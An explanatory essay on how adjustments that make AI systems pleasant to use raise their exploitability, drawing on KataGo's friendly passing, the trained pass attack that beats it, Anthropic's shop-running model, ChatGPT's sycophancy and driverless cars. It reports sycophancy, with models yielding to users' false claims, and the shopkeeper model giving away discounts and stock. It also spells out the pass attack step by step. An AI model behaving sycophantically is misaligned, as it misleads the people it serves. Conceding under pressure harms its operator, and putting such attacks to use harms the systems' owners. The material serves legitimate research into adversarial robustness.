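# How making AI systems pleasant to use changes how easily they can be exploited

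## What user-friendliness adjustments are and what it means to exploit them

Developers often change an AI system's behavior just to make it more pleasant to use. For example, they give a chatbot a warmer tone or have a shop's recommender show why it picked a product. Such a change can also let someone exploit the system for their own gain. This possibility has come up for systems as different as a board-game engine and a chatbot that runs a shop.

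KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. By then, some stones on the board are usually doomed but not yet captured, and under the rules most people use, the players agree to remove them. According to KataGo's release notes, version 1.8.1 introduced "friendly passing" for such rules. Once the opponent has passed and no move would gain anything, the program more often passes too, which spares the opponent a series of pointless captures. If the doomed stones still counted when the game ended, passing before capturing them could lose KataGo the game.

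In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let one of them run a small store in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that staff talked the model into giving them discount codes and even free goods, including a tungsten cube, and that the store lost money.

A user-friendliness adjustment is a change that developers make to an AI system's behaviour to make it more pleasant to use, rather than better at its task. Whether a change counts depends on this purpose, not on its effect. KataGo's passing is a clear example, since it adds nothing to the program's strength. The shopkeeper is a less clear example, because nobody set it up to hand out discounts. Anthropic speculates that its general training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That training is meant to make the assistant useful as much as pleasant.

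Both cases involve a trigger and a concession. The trigger is the situation in which the behaviour takes effect, such as an opponent's pass or a customer's plea. The concession is the game, price, claim or position that the system gives up but could have held. An attacker is anyone who chooses their behaviour to profit from the weakness, including a program trained to win or an ordinary customer who has noticed that asking twice works.

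The definition excludes two related kinds of change. A developer who retrains a medical chatbot on better data is improving its accuracy, even if users are happier afterwards. Guardrails, the trained or added behaviour that makes a system refuse harmful requests, are meant to prevent harm and often annoy people. They are also poor protection against concessions. Anthropic's shopkeeper refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, but it still gave away stock.

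### Where an adjustment sits

An adjustment can sit in the model's trained weights, in its system prompt, or in the code and settings of the product around it.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers usually start with a model trained on a large amount of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. In the next stage for ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together made the model sycophantic.

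A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator gives the model before any user speaks to it. The system prompt for Anthropic's shopkeeper gave it the task of generating profits.

Settings and hard-coded rules can adjust a system without instructions in ordinary language. KataGo's example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, has lines marked "for human-friendliness" that shorten a human opponent's wait. They cut the program's search (the number of positions it examines before moving) to half after the opponent passes once and to a quarter after two passes. The developers advise operators to disable these lines for controlled matches against other programs. Chatbots now have settings too. ChatGPT's users gained controls for warmth and enthusiasm in December 2025, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help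 page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists the choices for warmth as More, Default and Less. Such a menu may only add a line to the model's instructions, so settings and prompts can overlap. Together they make up the product layer, which is everything between the trained model and the user that shapes behaviour.

Where an adjustment is made determines who can undo it and how cleanly. When OpenAI saw the effects of its April update, it changed the system prompt on a Sunday night, which softened much of the problem. To remove the trained behaviour, it had to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours and also undid any other changes the update had made. An operator who builds on someone else's model may have no earlier version to return to.

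Evidence is mixed on whether an operator can stop a trained habit by telling the model to drop it. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) measured how much a user's stated opinion sways the answers of three open models, and found that an instruction to answer objectively made the effect stronger, by 8% on Qwen, 24% on Granite and 29% on OLMoE. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* report of December 2025, better prompts helped curb unwise discounts in the second phase of the company's shop experiment, although staff had also begun to tire of asking for them. The safest reading is that a prompt can sometimes suppress a trained habit, but nobody should assume it has worked without checking.

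The permanence of a trained character can also make a model harder to exploit. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, fine-tuned three open models to adopt 11 different characters and found that these withstood adversarial prompting better than characters set by a system prompt. An attacker may therefore find it easier to talk a model out of holding its prices if its firmness comes from a prompt rather than from training. The same durability would make a trained tendency to give in harder to correct.

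### Warmth and sycophancy

Warmth is the adjustment most often discussed for chatbots. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, through signs of friendliness, trustworthiness and sociability. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

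Warmth and sycophancy can look alike, and *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for telling them apart. A reply is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue (a belief, a preference, a flattering self-description), the reply moves towards that cue, and the move makes the reply less truthful, for example by leaving out a correction or not examining a premise. Kind words alone are never sycophantic under this rule. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who insists that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A good reply sympathizes with the user about the humiliation but maintains that the earth is not flat. The *FIGS* benchmark scores sympathy and firmness on the facts separately over ten-turn conversations. The eight models tested tended to fall short on one or the other, either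 yielding under sustained pressure or becoming cold when instructed to put accuracy first.

Warmth and sycophancy are distinct in principle, but whether developers can increase one without the other is an empirical question. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* states that changing the personality doesn't change ChatGPT's capabilities or safety rules. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test ChatGPT's personality settings, but their results suggest that such a statement could be true even if a warmer personality made answers less accurate. They fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warm models scored about the same on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model, and refused harmful requests about as often. However, they gave more wrong answers to factual and medical questions. Using a system prompt to make models warmer had similar effects,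 but they were smaller and less consistent.

### Exploitability and how to test for it

Exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent can gain against a fixed system than against an ideal one. Suppose a sales agent gives 20% off to anyone who asks three times, while an ideal seller would hold the price. The agent's exploitability is 20% of the price per sale, even in a month when no customer asks three times, because exploitability measures what the agent would concede to the best possible opponent.

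The exact exploitability of any complex system is impractical to calculate. Go has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, too many to work out the perfect reply to a given program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) therefore trained an opponent to beat KataGo and measured how often it won. A result like that gives a lower bound on the system's exploitability. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a system is hard to exploit, since a better attacker may later succeed.

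An ordinary-use test runs the system on typical inputs or opponents and reports average performance. In a worst-case test, someone searches for the inputs or strategy that make the system fail. If one customer in a hundred asks the imaginary sales agent three times, the average loss is 0.2% of revenue, which would barely show up in an ordinary-use test. A worst-case test would find the full 20% loss. The average would also soon rise, because customers talk to each other. The two measures differed in practice in Anthropic's second phase, when the shopkeeper became much better at good-faith business but was still easy to trick for staff who set out to do so.

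OpenAI's April update, which made the model more eager to please, passed its ordinary-use tests. Behavioural evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it, as one would expect from such a change. OpenAI also tested the model's guardrails against attackers, but those tests "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". None of the tests that could have delayed the launch tracked sycophancy.

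### Mistakes, yielding and profit

A system adjusted to be user-friendly may make more mistakes, give in to pressure, or let someone profit. Only the last is exploitation in the full sense, and proving that one of these happens does not prove that the others do.

The warmth experiment shows how easily a general rise in errors can be mistaken for a greater tendency to give in to users. On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user also stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points. Subtracting the first gap from the second suggests that roughly 4 points came from warm models giving in more readily.

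To show that a system has yielded to a user, a researcher has to establish that it would otherwise have answered correctly. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) count a model's agreement with a false claim, such as 18 − 12 is 5, only if the model answers 6 to a neutral version of the question. They also found that models represent agreeing with a false claim and praising the user separately, and that they could strengthen or weaken either behavior with little effect on the other. Training a model to stop praising users may therefore leave its tendency to yield unchanged.

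Even a filtered count of changed answers mixes how firmly the model held its answer with how strongly the user's claim influenced it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question with and without the claim. Suppose one model gives the right option 80% and a wrong one 10%, odds of eight to one. When a user backs the wrong option, the odds fall by a factor of four to two to one, and the model keeps its answer. A second model starts at 60% and 30%, or two to one. The same fourfold drop takes its odds to one to two, and it switches. A count of changed answers would label the first model resistant and the second sycophantic, even though the claim shifted the odds by the same factor in both.

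Yao and colleagues used this method to compare 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Every model that had been through only the initial text training already gave weight to a claim placed in the question, and gave it more weight when the claim came from a professor. Dropping an answer because the user later objected was largely absent at that stage but present in every version with later training. Developers make models agreeable during that later training, so the finding fits the idea that models start yielding to objections when they are made pleasant to use. It doesn't prove this, because the same stages also teach models to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

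Users in these experiments don't profit from pressuring the model. A user who badgers a chatbot into agreeing that 18 − 12 is 5 only gets a wrong answer. Some cases are less clear. In one FIGS scenario, an anxious employee presses the model to justify manipulated test data. If it gives in, the employee gets something they wanted and somebody else is harmed. In a negotiation, the other side clearly profits, because it gains from every concession. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) pitted AI buyers against a simulated seller who begged for a higher price. An off-the-shelf model earned a reward of −0.017 as the buyer, and the same model earned 0.695 after training in bargaining.

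A loss of this kind doesn't prove that the pleading worked, because the buyer may simply be bad at bargaining and would do as badly against a seller who never pleads. Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem in Go. Their trained opponent beats KataGo, which beats strong humans, yet human amateurs beat the trained opponent. This shows that the opponent wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by being better at Go overall. Attributing such a weakness to a user-friendliness adjustment also requires running the same attack on a version without the adjustment to see whether the profit shrinks. That takes minutes if the adjustment is a setting, but it requires a second model if the adjustment is a trained habit.

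### The kinds of evidence

If the rules and payoffs can be written down, researchers can use game theory to prove how much a yielding policy loses to a perfect opponent. This is feasible for a game or an auction, but nobody has managed it for an open-ended conversation. Researchers can also use adversarial search, in which they train a program or recruit people to beat a system. This shows that a profitable attack exists and establishes a minimum for how much it can gain, but it doesn't show how often people would choose to use it.

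Controlled experiments provide the best evidence about causes because they change one thing, such as a chatbot's tone, and hold the rest fixed. Most of those on chatbots score answers as right or wrong, so they measure mistakes and giving in to users, but any profit from exploiting these has to be inferred. Simulated markets measure that profit. However, the pleading sellers in these markets are models following a script, and people who need the money might plead quite differently.

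Reports from deployed systems involve real people with their own motives, but have no control group. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions between the two phases of its shop, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the better results. In an audit, outsiders test a running service, such as a recommender, without access to its internal workings. They can show that a product people use has a weakness, but usually not which design decision caused it.

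## What game theory predicts about polite and yielding systems

Game theory has an exact definition of exploitability for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Call the system's fixed way of playing its policy, π. For each strategy σ that an opponent might use, u(σ, π) is the opponent's average payoff. The best response is the strategy that makes this payoff as large as possible, and b(π) is what it earns. The value of the game, v, is what the opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly. Exploitability, as *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it, is the difference:

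ε(π) = b(π) − v, where b(π) = max<sub>σ</sub> u(σ, π)

Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, has a value of 0. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to play paper every round. This wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 points a round.

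The effect of an adjustment is the exploitability of the adjusted policy, π′, minus that of the original:

ε(π′) − ε(π) = b(π′) − b(π)

The value of the game cancels out, so a researcher doesn't need to know what perfect play would earn, but they do need the best response to each version. In a large game they can only approximate it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained opponents for this purpose in *Approximate Exploitability*, and in small games, where the exact answer is available, their estimates converged to it. In a large game the two estimates are only minimums, so subtracting one from the other can mislead. If one attacker wins 60% of games against the polite version of a program and another wins 10% against the original, the politeness may have caused the difference, or the second attacker may just have had worse training.

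### Who controls the trigger

Suppose a developer gives a strong board-game program a polite habit that takes effect in 1% of ordinary games and wrongly loses 2% of those. The habit then loses 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%, of all ordinary games, which is one in 5,000. Nobody would notice this in the program's win rate. The chance of seeing no such loss in n random games is 0.9998<sup>n</sup>, so a tester would need about 15,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

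An opponent that learns to bring about the losing situation in 90% of its games will win those games, even if it plays too badly to win any other way. The program hasn't changed, but its habit now loses it 4,500 times as many games. If the game is evenly balanced, two perfect players would each win half the time, so the program's exploitability is at least 40 percentage points.

Making the habit rarer doesn't necessarily help, because an attacker who can still set up the losing situation wins as often as before. If the developer narrows the habit to 0.1% of ordinary games, the average loss falls to 0.002% and the tester needs about 150,000 games to find a failure.

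How exploitable a concession is depends more on who controls its trigger than on how much it gives away in ordinary use. A café that gives a free coffee to one customer in a hundred, chosen at random, loses about 1% of its sales no matter who its customers are. A café that gives one to anybody who says it's their birthday loses about 0.3% if customers are honest, but could lose nearly everything if they aren't. The birthday offer is cheaper in ordinary use but much more exploitable. Many user-friendliness adjustments resemble the birthday offer, because developers build them to respond to something the user does, such as passing, complaining or sounding sad.

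An attacker may still have to give something up to make the system concede. A Go player who has to give up half the board to make a program pass early may gain nothing from the trick. The 90% in the example assumes that the attacker can set up the situation and still be ahead when the system concedes.

### Yielding and the game of chicken

A concession can also be more damaging to a system once other people expect it. The standard model is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used the payoffs below in an experiment. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other side's.

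| | Other side yields | Other side goes |
|---|---|---|
| **You yield** | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| **You go** | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

This game isn't zero-sum, since a crash is bad for both sides, so the formula for exploitability doesn't apply directly. Each side still has a best response, though. If the other side yields with probability p, yielding earns you 70p + 20(1 − p) and going earns you 100p, so going is better whenever p is above 40%. A system that always yields gives everyone else a reason to go, and when they do, it earns 20 instead of the 70 it would get if both sides yielded.

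On a real street, a pedestrian has much more to lose. If the pedestrian's payoff for a collision is −10,000 (a number invented for illustration) instead of 0, stepping out is the better choice only when the driver yields more than 99.7% of the time. A 1-in-300 chance that the driver is drunk or looking at a phone is enough to keep a sensible pedestrian on the kerb.

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to analyse what happens when driverless cars remove the chance that a driver won't stop. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for planners, he predicted that pedestrians would cross whenever a car had room to brake, that cyclists would ride in the middle of the lane, and that driverless cars might cut in front of one another. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes his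 comparison of a ride in such a car to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Driverless cars yield mainly for safety, not to be pleasant to use, but the same reasoning applies to any system that people expect to back down, and researchers have tested it on real roads.

The prediction holds only if people are willing to take advantage of a machine. Karpus and colleagues tested this by having people play one-off games for small sums against either a human or an AI that copied human play. In chicken, 69% of people yielded to a human and 56% to the AI, although they expected both to yield about equally often. In another game, where the second player chose after seeing that the first had cooperated, 75% returned a human's cooperation but only 34% returned the AI's. Exploiting a cooperative partner earned 100 points instead of 70 in both games, so certainty that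 the machine had already cooperated may have made people readier to exploit it. Karpus and colleagues also found that people felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI.

Evidence from pedestrians is less clear. Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, watched people encounter driverless pods in London. Only 11% of those crossing waited for the pod to pass, compared with 35–40% in earlier studies of ordinary vehicles elsewhere. However, 41% walked behind the pod rather than in front of it, and when a pod came towards people on a shared path, 95% moved aside. Hulse concluded that Millard-Ball's prediction "was not borne out", but warned that people might become bolder with experience. One man, who made a rude gesture when he finally let a pod pass, had deliberately stayed in front of it and forced it to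 crawl along behind him.

Some evidence supports the kind of learning Hulse had in mind. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had 33 people spend 20 minutes repeatedly crossing a road used by commercial robotaxis. Their trust in the cars rose, and people who said they were less inclined to yield to vehicles tended to trust the cars more. The researchers suggest that the cars rewarded careless or pushy pedestrians by always responding safely. But they measured trust, not risk-taking, and they had told people to cross as often as possible.

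Drivers seem to take advantage of self-driving cars in specific situations. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested 18 drivers on a Dutch road. The same professional drove the test car throughout, but on some runs it had a fake roof sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker. As the car approached, participants lowered a hand at the last moment they would still pull out in front of it. They accepted shorter gaps when the car appeared to be driverless, and even shorter ones after hearing good things about how it behaved. Those who had heard the good report also cut back in more closely after overtaking the car, but they didn't follow it any more closely. The researchers point out that drivers took liberties only when the other car was behind them and would have to brake.

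Other experiments found no such effect. *In the driver's mind* (2024) found that drivers overtaking with a car coming towards them behaved the same whether or not they believed that car was automated. The paper suggests that drivers take shorter gaps only in studies that tell them how the automated car behaves. That can't fully explain the Dutch result, since Soni and colleagues found shorter gaps before they had told participants how the car behaved.

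The largest comparison is *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026), which used recordings made by Waymo's driverless taxis. It found 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of a Waymo and 3,172 of a human driver cutting in front of another human-driven car nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymos and 9.57 metres for the others, and a similar difference remained when the researchers compared cars travelling at similar speeds. This fits the prediction, but the smaller gaps may not reflect exploitation. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were typically going about 7 km/h faster than it, compared with 4 km/h for the other group, so the gap was usually widening more quickly. Waymos also keep a larger distance from the car ahead, which may make it easier to cut in. The most dangerous cut-ins, with gaps under 5 metres,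 were rarer in front of Waymos (9.1% against 14.4%).

The field evidence suggests that some people take slightly more advantage of a machine they expect to yield. It doesn't yet support Millard-Ball's scenario in which pedestrians take over the streets, though few cities have had enough driverless cars to test this.

Waymo has meanwhile made its cars yield less. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the cars used to let other drivers go first at stop signs, and that the company then set out to make them "confidently assertive". A Waymo product director told Bindley that the change was necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He didn't say that people had been exploiting them. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes how Waymos repeatedly drove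 past a journalist at a marked crossing. The company explained that its software predicts whether a pedestrian will cross. In the payoff table, such behaviour brings p below 100% again. The car doesn't have to be willing to hit anyone, as long as pedestrians aren't sure that it will stop. But it also becomes less considerate to people who had no plan to exploit it.

### Rewards for feigned weakness

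Some systems go easier on people who are struggling, which gives stronger players a reason to pretend to struggle. Many video games adjust their difficulty to the player, and Capcom's 2005 horror game *Resident Evil 4* did so in secret. According to Engadget's *'Resident Evil 4' secretly adjusted its difficulty for you* (2015), enemies became more aggressive and did more damage if the player was doing well. The video *What Capcom Didnt Tell You About Resident Evil 4* shows the game also getting easier for a player who does badly. In a room with nine enemies, the two snipers disappear after the player has died there a few times.

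Players who know that a game gets easier when they die can exploit this. Critpoints' blog post *Adaptive Difficulty in Resident Evil 4* (2016) complains that in many places, dying to make enemies vanish is more efficient than fighting them. Nobody else loses anything when a player does this alone at home, but if a sales agent gives discounts to customers who say they're short of money, the seller pays for each discount given to someone who is pretending.

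Playing badly on purpose is much easier than playing well, so poor results are weak evidence of poor ability once they bring a reward. Capcom's secrecy helped for a while, because players couldn't aim for a reward they didn't know about. But WhatCulture's *10 Video Games That Rewarded You For Losing* notes that a strategy guide revealed the system a little over a year after the game's release.

People gain from pretending only if the concession is worth more to them than what they give up to get it. If each death meant replaying ten minutes of the game, few players would die on purpose to get rid of two snipers. But such a penalty also hurts the players who really are struggling, whom the designers wanted to help.

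### When niceness pays

The argument so far applies to separate encounters. When the same parties meet repeatedly, being nice can be the better strategy. The classic evidence comes from tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited researchers to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

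Tit for tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move, won Axelrod's first tournament. It also won a second, larger one, even though the entrants knew how it had won the first. Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to defect, and nice programs took the top eight places in the first tournament. They did well because they earned 3 points a round when they played each other, while programs that defected to gain an advantage often ended up in long runs of mutual punishment.

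Niceness gains nothing against an unconditional defector, a program that defects in every round. Over 200 rounds, tit for tat scores 199 against it and the defector scores 204. Tit for tat would have scored 200 by defecting throughout, so it loses only 1 point by cooperating in the first round. It is protected because it stops cooperating once the other side defects. A program that always cooperates would score 0 and give the defector 1,000.

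In matches this long, niceness is worthwhile even with only a few cooperative partners. Two tit-for-tat programs earn 600 points each when they play each other, so if everyone else always defects, tit for tat scores higher on average once it makes up more than about 0.25% of the opponents that each program meets. It never scores higher in matches of one or two rounds. The argument therefore depends on meeting the same partner many times and recognizing them. An attacker who opens a new account after every round can collect 5 points from tit for tat every time, as they could from a program that always cooperates. A chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations can be exploited in the same way.

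People may also cooperate less with a nice machine than with a nice person. Karpus and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which algorithms learned to draw people into cooperating over repeated rounds, but cooperation collapsed once people knew they were playing a machine.

### When a concession costs little or nothing

Tit for tat retaliates, which limits how much any one opponent can take from it. A developer can also set such a limit directly. Suppose an adjustment can give away at most c over a whole game and changes nothing else about how the system plays. Then no opposing strategy can earn more than c above what it earned before, so exploitability rises by at most c. For example, a sales agent that may take 5% off an order once can lose at most 5% of the order's price through the discount.

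The cap has to apply to the total. If the agent may take off 5% each time a customer asks, ten requests bring the price down by 40%. A cap on points is also little use in a game where only winning matters, such as Go, because a single point can decide the result.

A concession can also be harmless if the system can take it back. A shop could let its agent promise any discount as long as a manager approves the order before it ships. This works only if the manager spots the bad promises and the customer hasn't already benefited. Even a concession that can be taken back may waste time. A driverless car that stops for somebody who then doesn't cross loses only a few seconds, but a crowd of people could keep stopping it for hours.

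A program loses nothing by conceding when the outcome is already settled. When only the two kings are left on a chessboard, for example, neither side can win, so a program can agree to a draw without worsening its result. No reply could have earned the opponent more than the draw, so b(π′) equals b(π).

A system can be exploited if it uses an estimate to decide that the outcome is settled. Even if the estimate is right 99.9% of the time in ordinary games, an attacker can look for the positions where it is wrong. A safer rule has to hold against every possible reply. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo such a rule, which lets it pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside territory that its opponent could not take even if KataGo passed on every later turn. KataGo can then no longer lose by passing too early, but it has to play many of the pointless moves that friendly passing spares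 a human opponent.

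## Attacks on a Go program, and the dispute over its polite passing

Whether KataGo risks anything by passing early depends on how the players count the score. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Territory is the empty area that one player's stones enclose. A stone still on the board is dead if its owner could not save it from capture. A player with nothing left to gain can pass instead of placing a stone.

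After two passes end a game, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. If they disagree, they play on until the answer is clear or ask a referee. Programs can't easily reach this kind of agreement, so they often play under Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone left on the board as alive. Each side scores its own stones plus any empty area that touches only its own colour. A single uncaptured dead stone can therefore prevent the whole empty area around it from counting for either side.

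Suppose Black holds a corner of 60 points and White has enclosed the other 301. White's area contains 60 white stones, 21 dead black stones and 220 empty points that form one connected region. White also gets 6.5 points as compensation for moving second. Two humans would remove the dead stones and count 307.5 points for White and 60 for Black. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the dead stones stay on the board, so the 220 empty points touch both colours and count for neither player. Black wins 81 to 66.5. White could have won easily by capturing the dead stones before passing.

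### KataGo's settings for human comfort

Friendly passing is harmless when people count by agreement, and KataGo's developers tied it to the scoring rules from the start. According to KataGo's *Distributed Client Bugfixes, Friendly Passing, Engine Bugfixes*, it is active when the operator picks a named set of rules other than Tromp-Taylor, such as Japanese rules. An operator who specifies the rules one by one has to turn on the friendlyPassOk option, which is off by default. Likewise, KataGo's own final count leaves out dead stones only when the rules aren't Tromp-Taylor.

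This arrangement is safe as long as KataGo and whoever runs the match count in the same way. If White in the example were a KataGo set to Japanese rules, and the server counted every stone, White would lose by making a friendly pass. The opposite mismatch has also caused problems. In *Bug in KataGo 9x9*, a discussion on the Online Go Server forum, KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained that the program could treat an ordinary pass in a human game as a fatal mistake because it was analysing the game under Tromp-Taylor rules, which the players weren't using. He planned an option that would make KataGo assume that a pass cannot end the game. The example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, now has such an option, conservativePass, which is on by default.

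KataGo's other comfort settings limit how far it looks ahead. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. KataGo then checks the suggested moves by searching possible continuations. Its developers measure this search in visits, each of which adds about one position. The example file allows 500 visits a move. Some lines in the file cut the search after the opponent passes, and another cuts it to 40% when KataGo is almost certain to win. The file's advice to disable such lines in controlled matches against other programs applies to both.

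The limit therefore falls to 250 visits after one pass, to 125 after two, and to 200 in a clearly winning position. If KataGo multiplies these factors when they apply together, two passes and a winning position would reduce the limit to 50.

### The pass attack

Wang and colleagues began attacking KataGo in 2022. On the board, their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player, but it could also run KataGo's network on any position to see which move the network favoured. A real attacker could do the same, since KataGo is free to download.

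The attacker started as a randomly initialized network. It played about 92,000 games, almost all against fixed copies of KataGo that did not search, and it learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming that KataGo would play the way the attacker did. An untrained attacker would almost never beat the strongest version, so the researchers first set it against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each time it won more than half its games, they moved it on to a later version. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

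*Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, describes the strange way the attacker learned to play. The attacker builds a small territory in one corner and lets KataGo enclose the rest of the board. It then scatters weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them and win by a huge margin, but it passes before doing so. The attacker passes too, which ends the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the attacker gets its corner, and the empty points in KataGo's area count for neither player because of the stray stones.

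This trick won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when KataGo played without search. Without search, KataGo is about as good as a top-100 European player.

Wang and colleagues looked more closely at another 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and it won the other three, in which it didn't pass. After its last move in every game, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, but across all the games it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The attacker's network predicted the results almost perfectly, so neural networks can learn to recognize the danger.

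Much cruder play also won some games. The researchers wrote a program that played random moves near the edge of the board and passed whenever that would win. It won 45% of its games when KataGo played Black without search, and it beat an older KataGo network every time. Its wins against the newer network usually depended on the 6.5 points that White gets for moving second, whereas the trained attacker could win with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

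A small amount of search defeats the attack, because it lets KataGo check what happens if it passes and its opponent passes too. At 8 visits a move, the attacker still won 87.8% of games if it simulated KataGo's search exactly, and 15.3% if it assumed that KataGo wasn't searching. At 16 visits, the attacker won 8% even with the exact simulation. At 32 visits or more, it could no longer exploit KataGo.

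The example file's 500 visits are far above this range. The comfort settings might reduce them to 50, which would still be enough to stop this attacker. But an operator with a slow computer might set the limit at 100 visits, which the same reductions could cut to 10. Even 32 visits isn't guaranteed to be safe, because the attacker had trained only against a KataGo that didn't search. One that trained against a little search might have won against higher visit counts.

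### Whether politeness was to blame

Many Go players thought KataGo hadn't really lost. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on the Online Go Server's forum, the first person to reply looked at one of the final positions and declared KataGo the winner. Another player objected that the researchers "just beat the server, or the ruleset", and added that a KataGo made to clear the board before passing "wouldn't be fun for humans to play against". On this view, KataGo lost only because it played the way its users like.

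Wang and colleagues agree that a human might well pass in such a position, but they reject this explanation of the result. None of their games used KataGo's options for human-like play. The command they used for most games, which runs matches between copies of KataGo, doesn't support these options, and they disabled the options by hand in the rest. They had also set KataGo to play under the same version of Tromp-Taylor rules that they used to score the games, and under those rules its passes were clearly mistakes.

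The order of the passes is further evidence against the critics. KataGo's release notes describe friendly passing as a response to an opponent who has just passed, but in this attack KataGo passes first. Wang and colleagues describe the option more loosely, as promoting passing when the game seems nearly over, so it might have had some effect if it had been on. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the attack with friendlyPassOk on and off, so how much the option adds to KataGo's exploitability is unknown.

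A fair comparison would require training a new attacker as well as changing the setting. With friendly passing on, the obvious trick is to pass first when uncaptured dead stones put the attacker ahead, and hope that KataGo passes in reply. This could win the game unless the players remove dead stones before counting, and the attacker could choose when to try it. KataGo might still play on, because friendly passing applies only when no move would gain anything, and capturing a dead stone can gain a lot under Tromp-Taylor rules.

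People have exploited Go programs that pass too early. A former moderator of the Online Go Server recalled in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* that a cheat had found a way to provoke a bot into a premature pass and had used it on several accounts. The moderator tried to warn the bot's owner, got no answer for several days, and then shut down all the related bots. By then, a second person had started using the trick. The fix was fairly easy. The moderator withheld the technical details, so it is unclear whether a comfort setting was responsible or whether the bot was KataGo.

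Some critics shifted the argument to KataGo's training, since switching off an option doesn't undo what a network has already learned. KataGo learned by playing itself under randomly varied rules, which helps to make it useful as a teacher. Early passes are harmless under some of these rules. Under KataGo's official rules for territory scoring, two passes start a clean-up stage instead of ending the game, and players can then capture dead stones without losing points. Even the version of Tromp-Taylor that KataGo trained on discards dead stones in completely safe territory. A network trained on such games could easily learn to treat stray dead stones as unimportant.

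This explanation is more plausible than the first, but it doesn't show that KataGo was playing by human rules. The network receives the rules as an input, so it had the information to tell the cases apart. The version of Tromp-Taylor in the experiment was also at least as common in training as any other set of rules. Wu estimated its share at a few per cent, or as much as 20% if near-identical rules count. Search also corrected the mistake under the same rules. If KataGo had been playing for a human count, looking further ahead would have confirmed that it was safe to pass.

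Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged these positions because they were very different from those in its training games. That is compatible with the critics' account, since the network may have applied a pattern that had nearly always held to an unfamiliar position. Somebody could test the two explanations by training a network on Tromp-Taylor rules alone and attacking it in the same way. One player on the forum claimed to have found the trick more than a year earlier against Leela Zero, another Go program. If that is true, the weakness isn't unique to KataGo, but the player gave no details.

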